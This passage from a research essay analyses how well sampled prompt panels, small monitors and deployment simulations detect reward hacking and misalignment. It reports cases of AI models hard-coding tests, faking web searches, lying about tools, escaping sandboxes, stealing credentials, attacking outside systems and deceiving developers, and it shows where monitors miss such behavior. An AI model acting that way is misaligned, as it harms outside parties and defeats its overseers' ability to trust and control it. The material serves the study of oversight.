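The starting rate in these comparisons is an average over all prompts, while strata built on base-model outcomes depend on whether the prompts that the base model hacks most often are still the most hacked later. The poor link between starting rate and onset gives some reason to doubt that this ranking persists, but it isn't a direct test. The simulator's success suggests that each prompt's base rate is somewhat informative, at least when combined with data from earlier runs on how hacking spreads.

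In the lazy environment, among the starting model's rollouts that passed only the listed examples, ordinary wrong programs were fairly common and clear hard-coding was much rarer, but hard-coding came to dominate during training. If a developer's grader flags every program that passes the examples and fails the hidden tests, strata built from those flags would mostly reflect which prompts lead the starting model to write plausible but wrong code. Those strata might be nearly unrelated to where the model will learn to hard-code, in which case they would add little precision.

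A grader that records the kind of failure would help, since the developer could then put hard-coding in its own stratum. But very rare behavior is hard to find by screening. If the base model hacks on a prompt 5% of the time, there is an 81% chance that 4 screening rollouts will include no hack. Training generates many more rollouts. One pass through the 992 prompts with 16 rollouts each produces almost 16,000, in which a one-in-1,000 hack appears about 16 times.

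Deng and colleagues also ranked the training prompts by how strongly a reinforced hack on each one raised hacking on the others. The hacks on the top three were all shortcuts or hard-coding, which were not the most frequent failures. If hacking spreads this way, prompts that show no hacking at the start can develop it when hacks on other prompts are reinforced, which is a good reason to keep plenty of them in the subset.

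All of these results come from prompts the model was training on. A separate test pool measures whether hacking carries over to prompts that training never reinforced. Hacking may carry over later, or only in part, so the recorded onsets do not indicate when the hacking rate on a test panel would start to rise.

### Seventy-two questions and an alarm at 6%

Nghiem and colleagues used 72 open-ended questions to track *emergent misalignment*, in which training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. Their runs used supervised finetuning (training on example answers), not reinforcement learning. At each checkpoint, the model answered each question once, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The researchers labeled a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its usable answers were misaligned. They used these labels to train and test a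 less compute-intensive detector based on the model's internal activations, but the same rule could serve as an alarm.

With 72 usable answers, four misaligned ones make 5.6% and five make 6.9%, so the alarm needs five. The binomial distribution gives the chance of reaching five, if every question has the same rate:

| True rate of misaligned answers | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 1.4% | 0.3% |
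| 4% | 16% |
| 6% | 44% |
| 8% | 69% |
| 12% | 94% |
| 20% | over 99.9% |

When the true rate is 4%, which is below the limit, the test still raises an alarm 16% of the time, so the chance of at least one false alarm over the 13 checkpoints of a run is about 90%. When the true rate is 8%, the test fails to raise an alarm 31% of the time. It is quite good at telling a healthy model from a badly misaligned one, but unreliable in the range where a developer would want to notice a slow rise.

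The number of misaligned answers needed to trigger the alarm also depends on how many answers are usable. Nghiem and colleagues exclude refusals, incoherent answers and unrelated code. If 66 or fewer answers remain, four misaligned ones are enough. With 58 usable answers, the chance of an alarm at a true rate of 4% rises to 20%, while the chance of missing a true rate of 8% stays at 31%. A model that starts to refuse more often could therefore set off the alarm even if the answers it does give don't change.

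In one experiment, the activation-based detector missed six dangerous checkpoints. Their measured rates of misaligned answers were between 6.06% and 8.33%, or about four to six answers each. With so few, it is unclear whether the detector or the label was wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash regraded the final checkpoints of 36 runs and agreed with GPT-4o on every dangerous-or-safe label. This tested whether the labels depended on the judge, but both judges graded the same stored answers, one per question, so it did not test whether the labels would change if the models answered again.

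Sampling five answers per question would lower the two error rates to about 3.5% and 7%. This takes 360 answers per checkpoint, so a developer could do it only at checkpoints where the first 72 answers include three or more misaligned ones.

### Three examples at each of sixteen steps

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested an even smaller monitor. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on open-ended tasks that a judge model scored against a list of criteria. A second judge added a bonus whenever a response had a particular feature, such as a favored word or self-praise. Because the researchers chose the bonus, they knew exactly what the hack was.

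Hacking emerged in six of eight runs. The reference onset is the first step at which the average bonus and the feature's frequency among high-scoring responses both pass their thresholds. Wang and colleagues tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result as the onset. The bonus thresholds imply that the feature appeared in at least 16% to 24% of all responses at that step.

The monitor was a language model that read three examples, including the trained model's written reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. A second version also saw the reward. For comparison, the table includes an agent that could choose which steps to read and could compute its own statistics, but it saw no written reasoning.

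| Training data and rewarded feature | Reference onset | Three examples | Three examples with reward | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 332 | 290 | 482 |
| Instructions, favored words | 116 | 169 | 190 | 132 |
| Instructions, format | 301 | 283 | 263 | 383 |
| Health, favored words | 91 | missed | missed | 86 |
| Health, tone | 68 | missed | missed | 75 |
| Health, self-praise | 460 | missed | missed | 454 |

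Both small monitors missed three of the six runs. In the other three, the version without the reward was off by 146, 53 and 18 steps. Even these figures are unstable, because in four runs with repeated trials, the average variance between trials corresponds to a standard deviation of about 164 steps.

Small samples explain only part of this. If 20% of responses have the feature, all three examples in a sample will lack it 51% of the time, which could easily delay an alarm. The spacing between checkpoints also limits precision. In the instruction run with favored words, the last checkpoint was at step 631, so the 16 checkpoints were about 42 steps apart.

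But small samples are unlikely to explain the missed runs. In every run except the format one, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40 percentage points in the 100 steps after the onset. At a frequency of 60%, at least one of three examples will show the feature 94% of the time, so the monitor's samples almost certainly included it at later steps, and the monitor did not recognize it. The monitor judged each step separately, and a friendly closing line in a health answer looks normal unless it is compared with earlier checkpoints, which seldom wrote one. A fixed panel allows that comparison if someone has thought to look for the feature and the grader counts it the same way at every checkpoint.

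The agent found all six onsets, with errors of 4 to 82 steps. The largest error was in the format run, where hacking grew slowly and the 12 threshold pairs gave onsets from step 301 to step 443. In the successful searches Wang and colleagues describe, the agent read widely spaced steps, formed a guess about the hack, measured how common it was, and looked more closely at the steps around the rise. The agent used about 17 times as many tokens as the small monitor, but still cost only about five cents per run.

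A developer with saved checkpoints can search in a similar way by running the panel on every tenth checkpoint, then on the checkpoints in between where the rate rises. The method assumes that the rate rises once and stays up. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom) describes several long runs in which the model learned to hack, collapsed to almost no reward, and later learned to hack again. Checking only every tenth checkpoint could miss the first episode.

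### Curves from filtered prompts

Golechha, Black and Bloom, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, wanted to repeat a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic found that reward hacking led to broader misbehavior. For this they needed models that hack reliably, so they made their programming environment easy to cheat and hard to solve. It had three known flaws, and in many runs the prompt described them while asking the model not to use them. The researchers also removed the problems that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve in a single try, which left a set on which Sonnet scored about 5%. (On the attempts used for filtering, its score on the remaining problems was zero by construction, so the 5% is regression to the mean.)

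The harder problems made hacking more consistent, especially in the more capable models. The resulting curves show how quickly training reinforces a known exploit when honest work almost never earns the reward. They are useful for studying how hacking develops or comparing two countermeasures on the same problems.

Prompt sets filtered to hard problems do not measure the hack rate on ordinary tasks, or how much it rises. Suppose hard problems make up 20% of a pool, and the hack rate on them rises from 0% to 90%. If the rate on the remaining, solvable problems rises from 0% to 10%, the pool's rate rises to 26%. If it stays at 0%, the pool's rate rises to 18%. The hack rate measured on the hard problems alone is the same in both cases. A developer who wants an early warning from hard problems can sample them as a separate stratum and keep sampling the solvable ones.

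The environments in *SimHack* are also filtered to include only problems that LeetCode rates medium or hard. The onsets Deng and colleagues recorded might come later, or not at all, in a mixture with many easy problems.

*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* reports hack rates only for the test examples on which the researchers' built-in hack is possible, which is half of the examples in two of its three settings. In those two settings, the reported rates and increases are twice what they would be over the whole test set, so a reported 80% would be 40%. This restriction is safer than dropping prompts that the base model never hacked, because training cannot make the built-in hack possible on the omitted examples. However, the curve would not include any other exploit that the model found on those examples.

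Golechha and colleagues tested every checkpoint for broader misbehavior in one run. In each of the others, they tested a single checkpoint, picked by hand just after hacking had peaked. Results from those runs describe the model near its hacking peak and can't show whether broader misbehavior rose before, along with or after hacking.

### Misbehavior that the pool doesn't elicit

A model's misbehavior can be concentrated in one kind of prompt. The most misaligned model in one group of runs by Golechha and colleagues misbehaved 65% of the time on a test called Frame Colleague, but only 2.5% of the time on questions from the same source as the 72 that Nghiem and colleagues used. At that rate, the alarm based on those questions would go off about 3% of the time. Another model misbehaved 4% of the time on Frame Colleague and 18% of the time on a test called Monitor Disruption, so a developer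 can't assume that the most sensitive test for one model will also work for the next.

Averaging over tests helps only if the average is clearly defined. The published average for the first model is 12.8%, which equals the sum of its four test rates divided by six. The researchers had dropped two of the original six tests, but the average apparently still counts them as zeros. The average over the four remaining tests is 19.3%.

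The same training can also reduce one kind of misbehavior while increasing another. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) took 108 models that they had deliberately trained to misbehave and used seven methods to train them further to give consistent answers. This generally reduced reward hacking but increased sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. Depending on the method, sycophancy fell in only 12% to 42% of runs. A pool with only reward hacking prompts would have shown only the improvement. Africa and Mani excluded models that had not learned the intended misbehavior, which may make later reductions look slightly larger than they were, so the increases in sycophancy are more reliable than the reductions in reward hacking.

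In a 2026 experiment, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 production environments that it knew to be hackable. In simulated cybersecurity tasks, the model then broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. It appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader and no reward for misbehaving, so a pool made only of such tests would have missed this misbehavior.

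A pool with only a few relevant prompts is not much better. Suppose the model can see a grader in 2% of the prompts, and misbehavior on those prompts rises from 0% to 50%. The pool's overall rate rises by only 1 point. A simple random subset of 200 has about 4 of these prompts and would typically record 2 cases of misbehavior, too few to distinguish from noise. If the developer makes these prompts a stratum and draws 40 from it, the stratum's rate has a standard error of 8 points, and plotting it separately would show the rise clearly.

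A developer could not have identified this stratum from the base model's outcomes, because the checkpoint Anthropic started from never launched an unauthorized attack in these simulations. All the relevant prompts would have been in the never-hacked stratum with thousands of harmless ones. The developer has to define the stratum by the prompts' content, such as whether they mention a score or a grader and whether the task has an honest solution.

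Anthropic's tests of its released models had the same kind of gap. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviors involved, including a hacking exercise misconfigured so that the model can succeed only by going outside the permitted scope.

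## Deployed systems: representative samples against prompts chosen for difficulty

A developer can look for gaps in its tests systematically by writing down a forecast before a release and comparing it with real use afterwards. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this for OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using a random sample of past conversations to forecast each model's misbehavior. They compared these forecasts with ones based on prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved, and with ones that assumed nothing would change.

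### From old conversations to a forecast

OpenAI calls the method *Deployment Simulation*. It works as follows:

1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet, and add them to the list.
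4. Grade the replies with a fixed grader for each kind of misbehavior, and freeze the resulting rates as the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Each shortened conversation serves as a prompt, so the first step is to draw a simple random sample of real conversations. The researchers analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the results describe only part of OpenAI's traffic.

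They tracked 20 categories for GPT-5.4. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others were kinds of deception, such as lying about what a tool returned. They froze the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes, but made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect.

### Which way the rates moved

OpenAI also tests its models on "challenging prompts", which are real conversations that its existing models handled badly. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on these prompts do not represent those in average traffic, but a developer might still hope that the two move in the same direction.

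Williams and colleagues could check this for nine categories of disallowed content over three changes of model, a total of 27 comparisons. In 13 of them, the rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The random sample predicted the right direction in 12 of those 13, and the challenging prompts did in 7. The table shows the five cases where only the random sample was right.

| Category and change of model | Real use, per 100,000 replies | Random sample, per 100,000 replies | Failures on challenging prompts |
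|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism, GPT-5 to 5.1 | 0.1 → 2.0 | 0.7 → 1.3 | 0% → 0% |
| Extremism, GPT-5.1 to 5.2 | 2.0 → 0.8 | 1.9 → 1.3 | 0% → 0% |
| Extremism, GPT-5.2 to 5.4 | 0.8 → 4.6 | 0.8 → 1.3 | 0% → 0% |
| Violent wrongdoing, GPT-5 to 5.1 | 35.2 → 19.7 | 26.1 → 14.3 | 1.8% → 4.1% |
| Violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.2 to 5.4 | 24.9 → 15.9 | 26.2 → 15.9 | 2.1% → 2.9% |

The whole difference comes from two categories. In extremism, no model failed on any challenging prompt, and Williams and colleagues count such ties as misses. Without the ties, the random sample was right on 9 of 10 large changes and the challenging prompts on 7 of 10. For the 14 smaller changes, the challenging prompts were right 9 times and the random sample 8 times. The evidence therefore favors the random sample for large changes, but less strongly than the score of 12 to 7 suggests.

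### Why past failures can mislead about direction

The figures for violent wrongdoing look contradictory, since failures fell in real use while they rose on the challenging prompts. Both can happen if the challenging prompts represent a small part of real use. These invented numbers produce roughly the pattern seen from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1:

| Kind of conversation | Number | Failures, old model | Failures, new model |
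|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the challenging prompts | 100 | 2 | 4 |
| All others | 99,900 | 33 | 16 |
| Total | 100,000 | 35 | 20 |

A test set made only of the first kind shows failures doubling, although the total falls by 43%. The opposite error is more worrying for monitoring. Developers work on the failures they know about, so a new model may improve on those prompts while it starts to fail on others. A set built from old failures would then show progress, as the subset without never-hacked prompts did in the earlier example. Regression to the mean can add to this false progress.

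One unusual kind of prompt can also dominate a small specialized set. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the share of acceptable replies on the hate prompts fell from 94.3% for GPT-5.4 to 86.8% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. In a random sample of user prompts, the same grading mistake would affect the score only in proportion to how often users make such requests.

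### Forecasts against the assumption of no change

The simulation did less well against the assumption that every rate would stay the same. For GPT-5.4, it gave the better forecast in 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was not significantly better (p = 0.66). The score measures how improbable the observed counts are under each forecast, so common categories affect it most. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, as rates per 100,000 replies.

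| Category | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories that changed at least 1.5-fold, and in only 3 of the other 9. This split somewhat favors the simulation, because a forecast of no change is by definition off by at least 1.5-fold on every category in the first group. A developer also can't know beforehand which categories will change that much.

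In the comparisons with challenging prompts, the researchers predicted the direction from two simulated rates, one for each model, so an error that affects both equally cancels out. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, harassment rose from 32.0 to 70.4 per 100,000 in real use and from 27.5 to 38.6 in the simulation. The simulated rates were too low for both models and understated the rise, but the predicted direction was correct. But from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the simulated rates fell in all nine categories, while three of the real rates rose, one of them only marginally.

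OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports forecasts with a median error of 1.5-fold. Across 60 pairs of category and release, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale. That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some categories are hundreds of times more common than others. A forecast of no change would probably correlate strongly too.

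The forecasts registered before GPT-5.4's release did not significantly beat either alternative. The researchers then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts before seeing the outcomes. The new forecasts beat rate estimates based on the challenging prompts (p = 0.006). After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found an error that had made the rate estimates look worse than they were. Correcting it raised the p-value to 0.047, and they no longer treat the result as confirmatory.

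### Errors from the simulated environment

The largest forecasting error was for *calculator hacking*, a form of reward hacking that appeared with GPT-5.1, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The forecast implied a large drop from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate tripled.

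To find the cause of such errors, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 again on conversations from its own deployment. This splits each error into two factors:

forecast / real rate = (simulated on old conversations / simulated on new conversations) × (simulated on new conversations / real rate)

The first factor comes from the choice of conversations, and the second from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. For calculator hacking, the environment must therefore account for at least an 8-fold error. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating the replies with different software from that used to serve users, a problem they have since fixed. The GPT-5.5 system card, published in April 2026, still reported "sometimes significant biases" in the estimates.

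Agents that work with tools are harder to simulate, because their actions change files and outside systems. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees, a second model simulated the tools' responses. A judge model then compared a real rollout with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It wrongly chose the simulated rollout 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had no extra information. The error rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulating model could use the original rollout, the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

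A larger random subset can't correct an unrealistic test environment, and the estimate for a single behavior can be far off, as it was for calculator hacking. Before a training run, a developer can check the environment by testing a deployed model in it and comparing the results with how that model has behaved in real use.

### The detection floor

OpenAI does not expect the simulation to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Discovering an unknown behavior takes more cases than measuring a known one. For the audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations, the researchers assumed that they would recognize any new kind of misbehavior that appeared at least 10 times. A behavior that occurs in about 0.003% of conversations would appear 20 times on average in a sample of 700,000, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. They found no new kind of misbehavior.

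The assumption about recognition has little support so far. The automated audit would have found calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1, but that is only one behavior, it is fairly common, and the researchers already knew about it. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear even in a sample of one million.

### Public conversations instead of private ones

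Outside researchers can't sample OpenAI's private traffic, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested WildChat as a substitute. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older OpenAI models in exchange for sharing their chats. Sheahan and Carroll drew about 100,000 conversations at random, had five newer models write the final reply, and graded the replies in 19 categories.

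The resulting rates had a correlation of 0.65 with those in real use, and 95% were within a factor of about 11 of the real rates. For the three models that Williams and colleagues examined, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a category, they were right 63.9% of the time.

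WildChat's errors were largest in the six categories most closely tied to agentic work, about 37 times larger than in the rest. Two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, so the sample contains little of the long, tool-heavy work in which agentic failures arise.

Sheahan and Carroll also found evidence for artificial tests. They used a judge model to check replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts for any misaligned behavior, then compared the resulting ranking of models with the ranking from published Petri scores. Petri is Anthropic's tool for generating adversarial test conversations. For the 11 models in both sets, the rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97. Prompts designed to provoke misbehavior can therefore rank models well when the models differ enough. These 11 models came from several companies and generations, whereas neighboring training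 checkpoints are much more alike.

### From released models to checkpoints

One advantage of a training monitor over these forecasts is that it runs the same prompts throughout, so changes in what users ask can't affect its trend. In OpenAI's data, the typical category varied more from week to week under one model than between models, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of this.

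The sample sizes don't transfer to deployed systems. Fabricating facts was GPT-5.4's most common type of misbehavior, at 322 cases per 100,000 replies, yet a random subset of 200 conversations would more likely than not contain no cases. Lying about tools roughly tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. To detect that rise by Miller's standard of 2.8 standard errors, a developer would need a separate sample of about 10,600 conversations from each model.

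OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar result for coding agents. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same 54,218 internal tasks. Its monitor flagged severe misbehavior, such as disabling a monitoring system, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. It flagged milder misbehavior on 13.6% of Astra's tasks and 19.5% of Sol's. If each model ran on a separate random subset, detecting the difference in severe misbehavior would take about 30,000 tasks per model, while detecting the difference in mild misbehavior would take about 630. A small subset can therefore track mild misbehavior, but the rates of mild and severe misbehavior need not change together. Even in this comparison, Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol, although it had fewer flags overall.

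Realistic prompts also reduce the chance that the model recognizes a test. When asked to sort rollouts into tests and real use, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones, and about 99% or more of rollouts from conventional test sets as tests. If a model learns during training to recognize the monitor's prompts and behaves better on them, its measured hack rate will fall even if it still cheats as much on other prompts. OpenAI repeated its comparison of Astra and Sol on tasks where neither model's written reasoning mentioned being tested. Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags, so test awareness stated in the models' reasoning did not explain the improvement.

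### Keeping the difficult prompts

Difficult prompts produce far more failures per rollout than a random sample of real conversations. GPT-5.4 failed on 21% of the challenging harassment prompts but in only 0.063% of real replies. At those rates, 200 such prompts would yield about 42 failures, while a random sample would need about 66,000 conversations to yield as many. Staff can read these failures, which can reveal behavior too rare to show up in a random sample of practical size.

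In the simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, Astra received no flags at the highest severity level, which covers misbehavior that is part of a broader misaligned plan. However, the UK AI Security Institute found severe misbehavior when it tested the same model on difficult simulated cybersecurity tasks. In some rollouts, Astra wrote malicious code for an outside software project and invented identities to deceive the project's developers. It attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 rollouts when the instructions didn't specify whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

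But a single difficult set isn't enough. OpenAI's own test used hard cybersecurity problems with a forbidden shortcut planted in the surrounding infrastructure. Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of rollouts and Astra in none. A developer with only this test might have concluded that Astra no longer attacked systems outside its task.

How a developer should combine difficult and ordinary prompts depends on where the difficult ones come from. Handwritten or adversarial prompts from outside the pool make up no share of it, so no weight can make them part of H(t). The developer should keep them in a separate set, plot its results as a separate curve labeled as a stress test, and never average those results with the panel's.

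The pool's difficult prompts can form a stratum if the developer can sort the whole pool by a fixed rule before the run, such as by topic or by the base model's failures. The developer can then sample that stratum heavily and weight it by its true share of the pool, as long as the subset also includes the ordinary prompts. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of skewed sampling, with a correction, to estimate rarer risks.

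A related technique helps when a prompt itself seldom produces a failure. *Importance sampling* draws rollouts from a source that misbehaves more often than the model, then weights each rollout by

probability under the model / probability under the source

The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the model's own failure rate, provided the source can produce every failure that the model can. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to harmful outputs for a given prompt. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri blend a small Qwen model with a less safety-trained variant of it, and needed about a thirtieth as many rollouts as ordinary sampling. During training, an earlier or later checkpoint might serve as the variant. The method reduces only prediction noise, so the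 developer still needs enough prompts to cover the pool.
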